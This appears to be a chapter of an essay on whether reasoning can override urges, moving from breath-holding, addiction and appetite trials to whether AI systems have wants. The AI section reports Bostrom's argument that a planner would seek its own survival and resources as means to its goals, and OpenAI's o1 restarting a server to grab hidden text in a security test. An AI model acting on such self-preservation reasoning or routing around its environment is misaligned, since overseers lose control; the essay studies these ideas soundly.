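Healthy adults normally can't resist the urge to breathe for long enough to pass out, according to *Breath-holding and its breakpoint* (Parkes, 2005), a review of decades of experiments. In one experiment, people gave up when the oxygen pressure in their lungs had fallen from a normal level of about 100 millimetres of mercury to about 62, whereas people pass out at about 27. *Wavelet Analysis of Respiratory Muscle sEMG Signals during the Physiological Breakpoint* reports that only highly trained breath-holders can hold their breath until they pass out.

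When ten volunteers held their breath, they stopped their chests from moving, but the breathing rhythm generated by the brainstem continued. Parkes and colleagues tested for this rhythm by measuring heartbeats, because the heart normally speeds up a little with each breath in. The volunteers breathed extra oxygen beforehand so that they could hold their breath for several minutes, and during that time their hearts kept speeding up and slowing down as if they were still breathing.

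Towards the end of a long breath-hold, the diaphragm starts to contract by itself. *The application of breath-holding in sports* calls the time before these contractions start the "easy phase" and the time after that the "struggle phase". How long the struggle phase lasts depends partly on how much discomfort the person is willing to bear. In the experiments Parkes reviewed, people could hold their breath 13 to 19 per cent longer when they distracted themselves by doing mental arithmetic or squeezing a ball.

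Changes to the body can make a much bigger difference. Five patients with a rare condition seemed to lack the chemical sense that normally prompts breathing. They held their breath for almost twice as long as other people of the same age and sex, and the experimenters had to tell four of them to stop. Presumably they had a weaker urge to resist, rather than more determination.

The urge to breathe also depends on more than how badly someone needs air. In 1954, Fowler asked eight people to hold their breath for as long as they could, then gave them eight breaths of a gas with too little oxygen and too much carbon dioxide. This left their blood in a worse state, but they could immediately hold their breath for another 20 seconds. In the 1960s, Campbell and colleagues paralysed two conscious volunteers except for one arm, which they could signal with, and then turned off the ventilator. The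 volunteers reported no feeling of suffocation, and the anaesthetist turned it back on after about four minutes.

A later team repeated the experiment with three volunteers, who felt severely breathless and lasted no longer than usual. But numbing the nerves to the diaphragm roughly doubled how long people could hold their breath, so the urge may come partly from the diaphragm. Parkes, in *So what does cause the breakpoint of breath-holding?*, calls this idea largely speculative.

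Hunger is different because people can resist it until they die. In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland died on hunger strike after 46 to 73 days without food, though they could have ended their fasts at any meal.

The difference probably exists mainly because the brainstem can work the breathing muscles without any decision by the person, so someone holding her breath has to keep overriding it. No reflex makes a fasting prisoner cross his cell and pick up a spoon. Hunger can make eating attractive and keep drawing his attention to food, but he still has to act to eat, and he can fall asleep without breaking his fast.

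Hunger strikers commonly report that the worst hunger pangs fade after the first few days, so they probably don't have to resist hunger at its peak for two months. The 1981 deaths therefore show that a want people endorse can outlast hunger, but not that it could outlast hunger that never eased. The evidence also comes from unusually committed people, whose friends were dying for the same cause.

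### A week of ordinary desires

To find out what happens to ordinary desires, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, gave 205 adults in and around the German city of Würzburg a device that beeped seven times a day for a week. At each beep, the participants reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour, rated its strength, and said whether it conflicted with their goals, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it.

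Participants reported 7,827 desires, most often for food, sleep or drink. About 47 per cent of the desires conflicted at least slightly with another goal, and people tried to resist 42 per cent. They acted on 17 per cent of the desires they tried to resist, compared with 70 per cent of the others.

| Situation | Acted on the desire when not resisting | Acted on the desire when resisting |
|---|---|---|
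| All desires | 70% | 17% |
| Other people present | 73% | 18% |
| Nobody else present | 82% | 26% |
| Very drunk | 66% | 55% |

When people tried to resist a desire, they usually succeeded, even if the desire was very strong. They rated about 6 per cent of their desires "irresistible", the highest rating. When they tried to resist one of these, they gave in about 26 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the weakest desires.

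The figures for drunk people fit Scott Alexander's remark that alcohol makes it harder to do what he thinks best. But very drunk people also reported stronger desires than sober people did, so alcohol may strengthen urges as well as weaken control over them.

Resisting a desire didn't seem to weaken it, since people's ratings of a desire's strength weren't reliably related to whether they were resisting it. Hofmann and colleagues add that resistance might weaken desires in some situations and strengthen them in others, which would hide both effects. Still, the evidence suggests that resistance mostly kept these people from acting on their desires without changing how strong the desires were.

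The strength of a desire was also unrelated to whether it conflicted with a goal. This counts against the idea that the desires people disapprove of are especially strong. But the researchers didn't ask people to rate the strength of their goals on the same scale, so we can't use the results to directly compare urges with reflective preferences. Some of the reported desires were for work or sport, which many people would endorse.

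The success rate is probably too high. Someone who was resisting a piece of cake when she answered the questions might have eaten it later. People may also not have tried to resist when they expected to fail. The volunteers were mostly students, with an average age of 25.

Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, used the same reports to compare types of desire. People tried to resist 61 per cent of their desires for sleep and gave in to 15 per cent of the ones they resisted. For food, the figures were 44 and 22 per cent. Desires for sleep and sex were the strongest on average, and those for tobacco and alcohol the weakest. These averages cover a week and come mostly from people who were probably not addicted. A craving that is weak for most of the day can also be overwhelming for ten minutes, so the low averages for tobacco and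 alcohol don't show that addiction is mild.

### What hunger and pain do to attention

Loewenstein (1996) argues in *Out of Control* that intense hunger, pain, sleepiness, anger or drug craving narrows a person's attention. He calls these states *visceral factors*. A very hungry person cares more about food and less about almost everything else. She also cares more about food now than food tomorrow, even if she knows she will be just as hungry then. And she becomes more selfish, which is one reason interrogators have used hunger and lack of sleep to make prisoners betray their friends.

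Loewenstein thinks the narrowing applies only to things that would relieve the state. Hunger should make someone impatient for a meal but not for money, unless she can spend the money on food.

The more intense an urge is, the less reasoning can control it. Someone who is a little sleepy may sensibly decide to leave work early. Someone who finds it painful to get up may put her alarm clock on the other side of the room. At the extreme, drivers fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to.

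People are also bad at predicting how these states will affect them. In 1984, Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. Most said they would rather avoid it, but most changed their minds once they were in labour. Even women who had felt the pain of childbirth before made the same mistake.

It is reasonable to want pain relief during labour, and the women's earlier decision to go without it may have been mistaken because they didn't give enough weight to the pain. When an urge overturns a plan, we shouldn't assume that the plan was wiser.

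Loewenstein thinks addicts who have stopped taking a drug make a similar mistake. Their memory of how bad things were fades, they underestimate how strong the craving will be after a small dose, and they conclude that they can safely take one. Their reasoning may be sound apart from that false prediction.

### Wanting a drug without enjoying it

Some urges grow stronger even though the thing people want gives them no more pleasure than before. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, explain drug addiction this way. In vulnerable people, repeated bouts of drug use make the brain's dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. This change, called *sensitization*, can last for months or years after the person stops using the drug. Dopamine gives cues their power to motivate behaviour but does not produce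 pleasure, so someone can feel drawn to a drug more and more strongly while enjoying it less.

Berridge came to distinguish wanting a reward from liking it after an experiment that surprised him. Rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains never ate or drank voluntarily. But when researchers put a sugar solution into the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats did. They still seemed to like sugar, although they no longer did anything to get it.

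In another study, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too small to feel, or another for salt water. They said that both buttons gave them nothing and that they had pressed them equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Their behaviour showed a want they didn't know they had, so they could hardly have reasoned about it.

Many scientists think that addicts take drugs mainly to stop the bad feelings of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that this is often one of addicts' motives. But people also relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and some drugs that cause only weak withdrawal are very addictive. Sensitization doesn't happen to everyone. Of people who try heroin, between 25 and 40 per cent become addicted, and many people who misuse drugs in their twenties stop by themselves in their thirties or forties.

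### Rats that kept touching a rod that hurt them

Rats can even come to pursue something painful. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, put rats in a box with a metal rod that gave an electric shock when touched. Ordinary rats touched it once or twice and then kept away, and many tried to bury it. In other rats, the researchers had made neurons in part of the amygdala respond to light. Whenever one of these rats came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser switched the neurons on.

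These rats kept going back to the rod. On average they took five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. Each shock made them jump and pull away, as it did other rats, but they soon returned to sniff the rod, and many chewed it. When the researchers put a barrier in the way, the rats climbed over it. They also worked to hear a sound they had heard near the rod.

The rats might have kept returning to the rod because the laser felt good. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, tested this by letting rats turn the laser on themselves, with no rod in the box. About 40 per cent of the rats that had been attracted to the rod never did so, yet they had taken almost as many shocks as the others. Warlow and colleagues had also found that the laser didn't make rats interested in a block of wood or in a similar rod with no electricity. The laser seems to have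 made the rod itself attractive, although for some rats it may have been a reward too.

The attraction depended on the rats' brain activity at the time. When Nguyen and Berridge left the laser off for a day, the number of shocks fell by more than three quarters, and when they turned it on again, the rats went back to the rod. Warlow's rats even tried to bury the rod once the laser was off. They had evidently learned that it hurt, but knowing this did not keep them away while the laser was on.

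Unlike the salt that rats suddenly wanted in the earlier experiment, the shock rod met no bodily need. The shock-rod experiment shows that a mammal's brain can produce a strong want for something that the animal has good reason to avoid and that apparently never stops hurting. However, a laser in the amygdala is not a model of everyday temptation, and a rat can't say whether it thinks approaching the rod is a good idea.

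### Picturing a temptation differently

Thinking about something differently can sometimes make it less attractive, even when knowing that it is bad doesn't. The psychologist Walter Mischel left children alone in a room, where they could ring a bell to get a small treat straight away or get a better one by waiting for the experimenter to come back. They found it harder to wait when they could see either treat, even the better one. Loewenstein reports that they waited longer if they saw only a photograph of the treats, or if they imagined chocolate bars as little brown logs.

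In an experiment that Mischel and Nancy Baker published in 1975, children who imagined the treats in front of them as something inedible waited more than twice as long as children who thought about how good the treats would taste.

A child who imagines chocolate as a log still knows that it is chocolate, and she has learned nothing new about whether it is worth waiting. Picturing a log helps her wait, rather than the conclusion of an argument. This is evidence for the view, which Byrnes shares, that people control themselves partly by controlling which thoughts they hold in mind.

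The same method can weaken drug cravings. In 2010, Hedy Kober and colleagues showed smokers pictures of cigarettes and asked them to think either about the immediate pleasure of smoking or about its long-term harm. The smokers reported less craving when they thought about the harm. But they were following instructions in a laboratory for a few seconds at a time, so the study doesn't show that the method would keep them from smoking at a party.

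Less often, a thought removes an urge altogether. Robinson and Berridge give a possible example. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes on a long flight until the plane is about to land. Their need for nicotine presumably grows throughout the flight, so if craving depended only on that need, it should grow steadily too. Knowing that they can't smoke seems to stop the urge from arising. But this may not be reasoning, because they could have learned over many flights to associate planes with not smoking.

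### Staying away from temptation

Avoiding an urge is often easier than fighting one. Hofmann and colleagues found that volunteers who scored high on a self-control questionnaire tried to resist their desires less often than low scorers did, in about 35 per cent of cases compared with 42 per cent. The researchers had expected that high scorers might instead be better at resisting. High scorers also had slightly weaker desires, and independent judges rated the things they wanted as less of a problem.

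The researchers suggest that these people arrange their lives so that they meet fewer temptations. That is plausible, but perhaps they were just born with milder appetites, which the questionnaire measured as self-control. A week of data can't separate the two explanations. *Beyond resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) proposes that self-control also includes indulging at well-chosen times, but leaves open whether people do this on purpose or because they plan well in general. *Self-control in daily life* reports that the strategies people use are about equally effective, and that using several at once works especially well.

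People can also set up a penalty for giving in later. This kind of self-binding mostly serves wants that people endorse, as when the hunger striker announces her fast in public. In 2010, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman published a trial in which they offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance would go to charity if a urine test six months later showed they had been smoking. Smokers offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't.

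This effect is averaged over everyone who received the offer, but only 11 per cent of them opened an account. If the offer made no difference to the rest, it must have raised the success rate of those who signed up by nearly 30 percentage points. The account gave them another reason not to smoke, which they had chosen when their craving was weaker. It probably didn't change the craving they felt when a friend lit a cigarette.

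Loewenstein's account suggests why so few people signed up. Someone who underestimates her future cravings sees no need to protect herself against them. Reasoning can be very effective before a craving starts, but only for people who correctly predict how poorly it will control the craving later.

### Does self-control run out?

Many psychologists used to believe in *ego depletion*, the idea that resisting one temptation uses up a limited supply of self-control, leaving less for the next. Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) thought they had found it in daily life, because people who had resisted desires more often and more recently were worse at resisting later the same day.

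Large experiments have since failed to confirm the idea. In 2016, Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues published a test by 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 people. People who had just done a task that required self-control did worse on the next one by 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no effect. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs, one of the researchers on the German study, and her colleagues published a test by 36 laboratories with more than 3,500 people. They found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which was again too small to be reliable.

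The tasks in these experiments lasted only a few minutes, so people may still find it harder to control themselves after a long, tiring day. But the Würzburg results have other possible explanations. For example, a bad day may bring more and stronger temptations, so that people both resist more and fail more. If so, their failures late in the day might not mean that they had used up their self-control.

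### The same advice, with and without a drug

Trials of drugs that reduce appetite provide the clearest comparison between reasoning against an urge and weakening it chemically. John Wilding and colleagues published a trial of semaglutide in 2021 in which all 1,961 participants, adults who were overweight or obese, received regular counselling on diet and exercise. About two thirds also received a weekly injection of the drug, and the rest received a placebo. After 68 weeks, the placebo group had lost an average of 2.4 per cent of their weight, and the semaglutide group had lost 14.9 per cent.

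Newer drugs have widened the gap. In December 2025, Eli Lilly announced results for retatrutide in people with obesity and painful knees. Those who stayed on the highest dose lost about 29 per cent of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with about 2 per cent on placebo. Retatrutide may also make the body burn more energy, so semaglutide is better evidence of what a change in appetite can do. In a smaller trial, people taking semaglutide ate 35 per cent less than people on placebo when they could eat as much lunch as they liked, and they reported less hunger and fewer cravings.

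Both groups in Wilding's trial had heard the same arguments for eating less, and both wanted to lose weight enough to join a trial that lasted more than a year. The drug seems to have weakened the urge to eat; it didn't give anyone a better argument for eating less. Dopamine drugs similarly restored KD's interest in finding a job without giving him a new reason to look for one.

The trial doesn't show that advice is useless, because it had no comparison group without advice. Body weight is also an imperfect measure of self-control. People burn less energy when they eat less, so someone in the placebo group could have resisted food many times and still lost little weight. Many people on the drug also felt sick, which would put them off food.

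A group of the participants later stopped both the drug and the counselling, and within a year they regained about two thirds of the weight they had lost, which fits the same explanation. They presumably still believed that it was better to weigh less.

The participants still used reasoning when they decided to take a drug that would change what they wanted. People can't usually argue themselves out of being hungry, but they can work out what would make them less hungry and then do it. Bill went to concerts for a similar reason, although he was trying to gain a want rather than lose one.

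### Stronger, or only nearer?

People can act on one want over another just because its object is nearer, so someone who eats a cake she had resolved not to eat doesn't necessarily have urges that are stronger than her considered wants. Economists describe this effect with a simple model in which people multiply the value of anything they can't have immediately by a fraction, β.

Suppose that eating a cake is worth 10 to a dieter, the later benefit of refusing it is worth 15, and β is 0.6. The day before, both are in the future, so she values the cake at 0.6 × 10 = 6 and refusing it at 0.6 × 15 = 9, and she plans to refuse. When the cake is in front of her, it is worth the full 10, while the benefit of refusing is still worth only 9, so she eats it. Her choice changes only because of the timing, since the cake is still worth 10 to her and refusing it 15 before any discounting.

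Loewenstein thinks this model is incomplete because it treats all pleasures alike. It can't explain why people are so much more impulsive about food, sex and drugs than about most other things. It also can't explain why a bakery can sell more by blowing the smell of its biscuits into a shopping centre, since the smell doesn't make the biscuits available any sooner. And if nearness in time were all that mattered, some of the pregnant women should have changed their minds about anaesthesia as the birth approached, but none did until labour began.

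On his account, the bodily state makes a person value the thing itself more. If the smell of the cake makes the dieter hungry enough to value it at 16, the cake will outweigh the diet even if she doesn't discount the diet's benefits for delay. Her urge really is stronger, but only until the hunger passes. In Hofmann's study, the typical desire had already lasted 16 to 20 minutes when people reported it.

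Byrnes doesn't think either kind of want is stronger in general. He compares the conflict between thirst and friendship to one between thirst and hunger, where the outcome depends on how thirsty and how hungry the person is. A slightly thirsty man won't stab his friend to get his drink, but a man who is dying of thirst might. One reader replied that nobody, however desperate, would stab a friend because he had gone without fun for too long. This suggests that bodily urges can become stronger than most other wants ever do.

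That seems right about air, and perhaps about water. It is less clear for food, because the hunger strikers who died in 1981 went without it for weeks out of loyalty to a cause and to each other. By the philosophers' test, the stronger of two wants is the one a person acts on when she can satisfy only one. Their loyalty was stronger than their hunger by that test, though it was probably never as intense as hunger is on the second day of a fast.

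Urges are also harder to remove with information than instrumental wants, such as the commuter's want for an umbrella. The same is true of anything people want for its own sake, so an argument would be just as unlikely to stop a father from wanting his child to do well. Hunger and itches are unusual in that they keep interrupting whatever a person is doing.

People need a plan to act on a want that doesn't interrupt them. Someone who sets up a monthly pension payment, for example, can save for decades without having to feel the want to save.

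## Do AI systems want anything, and could they reason their way to new wants?

A computer program that plans might pursue all its goals the way a person saves for a pension, with no hunger or itches to interrupt it. Philosophers used to discuss such programs mainly as thought experiments. Researchers now also run experiments on language models, which learn to predict text before companies train them further to act as assistants.

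### Any intelligence with any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) applied Hume's separation of reason and desire to machines. He proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A program far more intelligent than any person might have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating digits of pi.

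Bostrom, too, counts a mind as intelligent if it plans well, whatever its goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom can agree and still count the man as intelligent, because the man could be an excellent planner.

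If Hume was right that beliefs alone can't motivate, then nothing a machine learns will force it to adopt a new goal. But Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have one desire so strong that no desire produced by its beliefs could outweigh it. It might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. Or engineers might build a machine that had nothing like beliefs and desires but still pursued whatever goal they gave it. This last suggestion is the weakest, since it more or less assumes that such a machine is possible.

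The thesis has minor exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible. It doesn't predict which goals a machine will end up with, or how hard it would be to give the machine a particular goal. It also leaves open whether a machine that already wants something could reason its way to a new final want. A Kantian could accept the thesis and say that the sand-counter is clever but not fully rational. Bostrom allows for this, because he grants that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but he argues that a machine could plan superbly without being able to fully understand them.

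### Wanting to survive without fearing death

Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that planners with very different final goals would want many of the same things as means to those goals. Suppose a program's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It calculates a million a day and will break down in 100 days, so it would produce 100 million. If it spends one day on repairs, it will last 200 days in total and produce 199 million. A good planner will therefore do the repairs, even if nobody has given it a survival drive.

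The same reasoning applies to getting resources, better technology and more intelligence. It also applies to keeping one's present goals, which is why the campaigner for disarmament refused a drug that would have made him content with the world. Even a program with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could go on using resources to check that it had really made 32, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

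But these wants depend on circumstances. More resources aren't worth having if getting them takes too much effort, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much knowledge of its own. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it finds a good rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its brain.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests a felt pull that willpower might resist. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally call that a drive. The pi program wants to survive only as a means of producing more digits. It would switch itself off at once if that produced more of them, whereas a hunger striker still feels hungry after deciding not to eat.

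### Does training select for wanting?

Bostrom's argument starts with a planner that already has a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the dangers of advanced AI, argue that developers are likely to create such planners without meaning to. In *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call behaviour "wantlike" if it steers towards a result despite obstacles. A rock rolling downhill doesn't qualify, but an object that kept changing course to avoid ravines until it reached the bottom would.

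A thermostat barely counts as wanting anything. It keeps a house between 70 and 74°F, but if its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heater forever. Animals can be more flexible, though this varies even within a species. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow and go inside to inspect the burrow before bringing the cricket in. Whenever he moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and she did this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution kept producing animals that behaved more as if they wanted things because flexible strategies work against more obstacles. A driver with a map, for example, copes better with a closed road than one who has memorised a list of turns.

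*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* applies this to AI. Developers reward programs for succeeding at hard tasks. Success takes persistence and replanning, so training strengthens whatever makes a program persist. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text, but the server had failed to start. The model started a new copy of the server and got the text from it. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve problems in general, not to hack.

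Yudkowsky and Soares add that the resulting wants may not match what the training rewarded. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them separate wants for things like hot meals and attractive mates. Pursuing those things led to descendants reliably enough until people invented contraception.

The argument is convincing about persistence but less so about final wants, because o1 was doing what the testers had asked. A program could be very persistent at any task someone gave it and still pursue nothing between tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give a machine some goals of its own, as evolution did with people, but o1's behaviour doesn't show that this happened.

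### What language models choose

Researchers usually look for a language model's own preferences by making it choose repeatedly between two options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to account for any bias towards one letter.

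They then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much that utility fluctuates. On this account, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ).

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the difference into a probability. If the parrot's average utility is 1 point higher than the alternative's and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. If one set of numbers predicts nearly all of a model's choices, the model's preferences are consistent with one another.

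Larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60 per cent of the time. They also tended to rate a situation more highly if it was likely to lead to something they rated highly, as instrumental wants should work. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones.

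Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that preferences like these amount to coherent values. If a model prefers feeding a village to building a library, it should also prefer feeding two villages to building the library. The researchers took 100 outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A consistent model should never become less likely to choose an outcome as it improves, but on average only 59.5 per cent of the sequences met this standard. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time, so the failures did not come from misunderstanding which version was better.

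The test is strict, because one small dip fails a whole sequence, and most sequences did rise overall. Still, a model whose choices came from a single scale of value should have done much better. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. GPT-5.4 passed 41 per cent of the time, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54 per cent of the time.

Letting these two models reason before answering raised their scores to 59 and 74 per cent, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 80 to 71. Ajayi and colleagues think reasoning brings out an order that is already there, because it helped least on subjects such as religion, where the models were least consistent to begin with.

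### Choosing something and working for it

A model that states a preference in a questionnaire doesn't have to act on it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they had chosen. In one experiment, models chose between doing a job and doing twice as much of it. They chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even when both kinds of job required the same amount of text. The difference was larger in more capable models.

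The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome. Their favourite questions were ones the researchers had designed to draw out the kind of text models write when they can write anything. That text varies little. A model that labelled 400 such essays classed 84 per cent as "contemplative", and memory was the most common subject.

Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison in *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) because its choices were hypothetical. Their own design is better, but it borrows an assumption from experiments on people, that facing the consequences of a choice gives the chooser a reason to pick what it prefers. This is true of someone who has to eat the dessert she picks. But having to convert 160 temperatures gives a model such a reason only if it already minds converting temperatures, which is what the experiment was meant to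 find out.

A more demanding test is whether a model will work harder for something it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) worked out what seven models preferred well enough to predict about 94 per cent of their other choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other models, which didn't know what was at stake, compared pairs of entries.

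| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51% |
| Plea to do its best, or no plea | 77% |
| "You are world-class", or "you are skilled" | 61% |
| Harmful cause, or no cause | 41% |

The models wrote better when told to try hard, but not when offered an outcome they preferred, even saving 1,000 lives. They are a little like the patients with damaged basal ganglia whose skin responded when money was at stake but who didn't squeeze a handgrip harder to win it.

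The models wrote worse when the fictional sponsor's cause was harmful, so the sponsor being fictional probably doesn't explain the lack of effect elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so a trained aversion may affect how well a model writes even if a preference found by questionnaire does not. They didn't test the most advanced models available.

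Models are also poor at describing their own priorities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models medical cases and asked how likely the disease was, then whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. From the answers, they inferred how heavily each model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. These inferred priorities matched 61 to 82 per cent of the decisions, while the priorities the models reported matched 24 to 58 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the inferred priorities, because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions.

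Preferences inferred from behaviour in one setting sometimes predict behaviour in another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which each player gains by taking more than their share. Standard preference questionnaires didn't consistently predict how the models played, but their play in one game helped to predict their play in the others. So the models seem to have some stable tendencies, even if questionnaires are a bad way to find them.

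### Imitation, reward or the wording of the question

Some of these preferences may exist only because of how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal" or "depends" when comparing values such as truthfulness and privacy. Every model did so at least 48 per cent of the time, and some almost always did. A model forced to pick one value might appear to have a preference when it has none.

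Leaving out these neutral answers made the remaining preferences more informative. For one large Llama model, the correlation between its stated values and its choices in detailed dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when neutral answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few definite choices remained.

Preferences also depend on how the prompt is worded. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that the choice of prompt can switch a preference on or off, and that decisive or judgmental words bring out stronger preferences than aesthetic ones. But wording can't be the whole explanation. Wang's 20 models came from ten companies and largely agreed about which kinds of question they preferred, and it is hard to see why wording alone would make them agree.

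Imitation would explain the agreement better, because language models learn from much the same text, written by people who find alphabetical sorting dull. Mazeika and colleagues likewise suspect that models' preferences become more alike as the models get larger because they share training text.

If models imitate people, their preferences should depend on whom they are imitating, and they do. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of activity inside two models that predicted which tasks they would choose. When they strengthened the pattern for one task and weakened it for the other in one of the models, Gemma 3, it had about a 99 per cent chance of choosing the first task. Reversing the change lowered that chance to about 1 per cent. When they told the model to play an evil character, the pattern was stronger for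 harmful tasks than for harmless ones. The model seems to have an internal signal for "good", but what it counts as good depends partly on the character it is playing.

Reward probably matters as well. After learning from text, most models are trained further with rewards for helpful and harmless answers, and Wang's models preferred questions they could answer helpfully and avoided risky ones. Wang and colleagues think reward can't easily explain their other preferences, since developers reward models for doing tedious work. But reward can have unintended effects, and the researchers had no models without this further training for comparison.

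Ajayi and colleagues tested an early version of GLM-4.5 that had learned only from text. It passed their consistency test 10 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the finished version, although its choices tended in the right direction. This suggests that models get rough preferences from text and that later training makes those preferences more consistent. But this is only one model, and the researchers had to score it differently.

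If language models get their preferences mainly from imitation, they are an odd case for the view that wants grow out of innate drives. An agent whose reward is always zero has no reason to prefer winning to losing, but a program can learn to write like someone who wants to win without being rewarded for winning. The drives behind its preferences would then be those of the people who wrote the text it learned from.

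### What would count as wanting?

Whether any of these models wants anything depends partly on what wanting is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as though it had them. This view fits the broad definition of a want as a disposition. Harvey Lederman and Simon Goldstein, one of Wang's co-authors, have applied it to ChatGPT.

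By this standard, a model that reliably avoids tedious tasks has at least a minimal kind of want. The standard is harder to meet for grander preferences. If someone says he would love to save 1,000 lives but makes no extra effort when he could, we have little reason to think he wants to. Zhou and Ackerman draw a similar conclusion about their models.

Timothy Schroeder has a stricter theory, which ties desire to a system that learns from reward. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who worked with Gilg on the Gemma experiments, has argued that some programs trained by reward count as agents. On Schroeder's theory, there is a stronger case that a language model has wants if it was trained by reward than if it only learned to predict text. But most models don't keep learning from reward once people are using them. A person who stopped learning from reward would keep her old wants but couldn't acquire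 new ones the way a baby comes to want its mother.

Galen Strawson thinks feeling is more central to desire than action. He imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground that care a great deal about whether the sun comes out but can't do anything. If they have desires, as he believed, a disposition to act isn't necessary for wanting. Language models may be the opposite, since they act but may feel nothing. The experiments described here can't show whether they feel anything. The pattern in Gemma works as a signal for "good", but a signal can steer choices without any enjoyment, as the experiment with cocaine users showed.

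### Training a model on reasons

Gilg and colleagues gave a model a new preference with one sentence and no argument. When they told the model that it adored cheese, it became more likely to choose tasks about cheese, and the internal pattern changed to match. But the sentence worked only because earlier training had made the model inclined to play whatever part a prompt describes, so the new preference depended on an older disposition, much as a Humean would expect.

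Developers have begun to give models reasons as well as instructions. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and care. The company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover, and that it was exploring ways to teach them why its principles matter.

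Training a model on an argument does not show that it can reason itself into a new want, because being trained on an argument is different from being persuaded by it. The training process adjusts the model until its answers agree with the argument, and it could do the same with a bad argument.

Developers could test how much the reasons contribute by training two models to behave in the same way and giving only one of them the reasons. If that model behaved better in unfamiliar situations, the reasons would have made a difference. Developers could then show it a sound refutation of those reasons. If it gave up the behaviour, its preference would depend on the argument, as the woman's concern for hens might. Even then, its tendency to act on such arguments would have come from training.

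### Building in a drive to care

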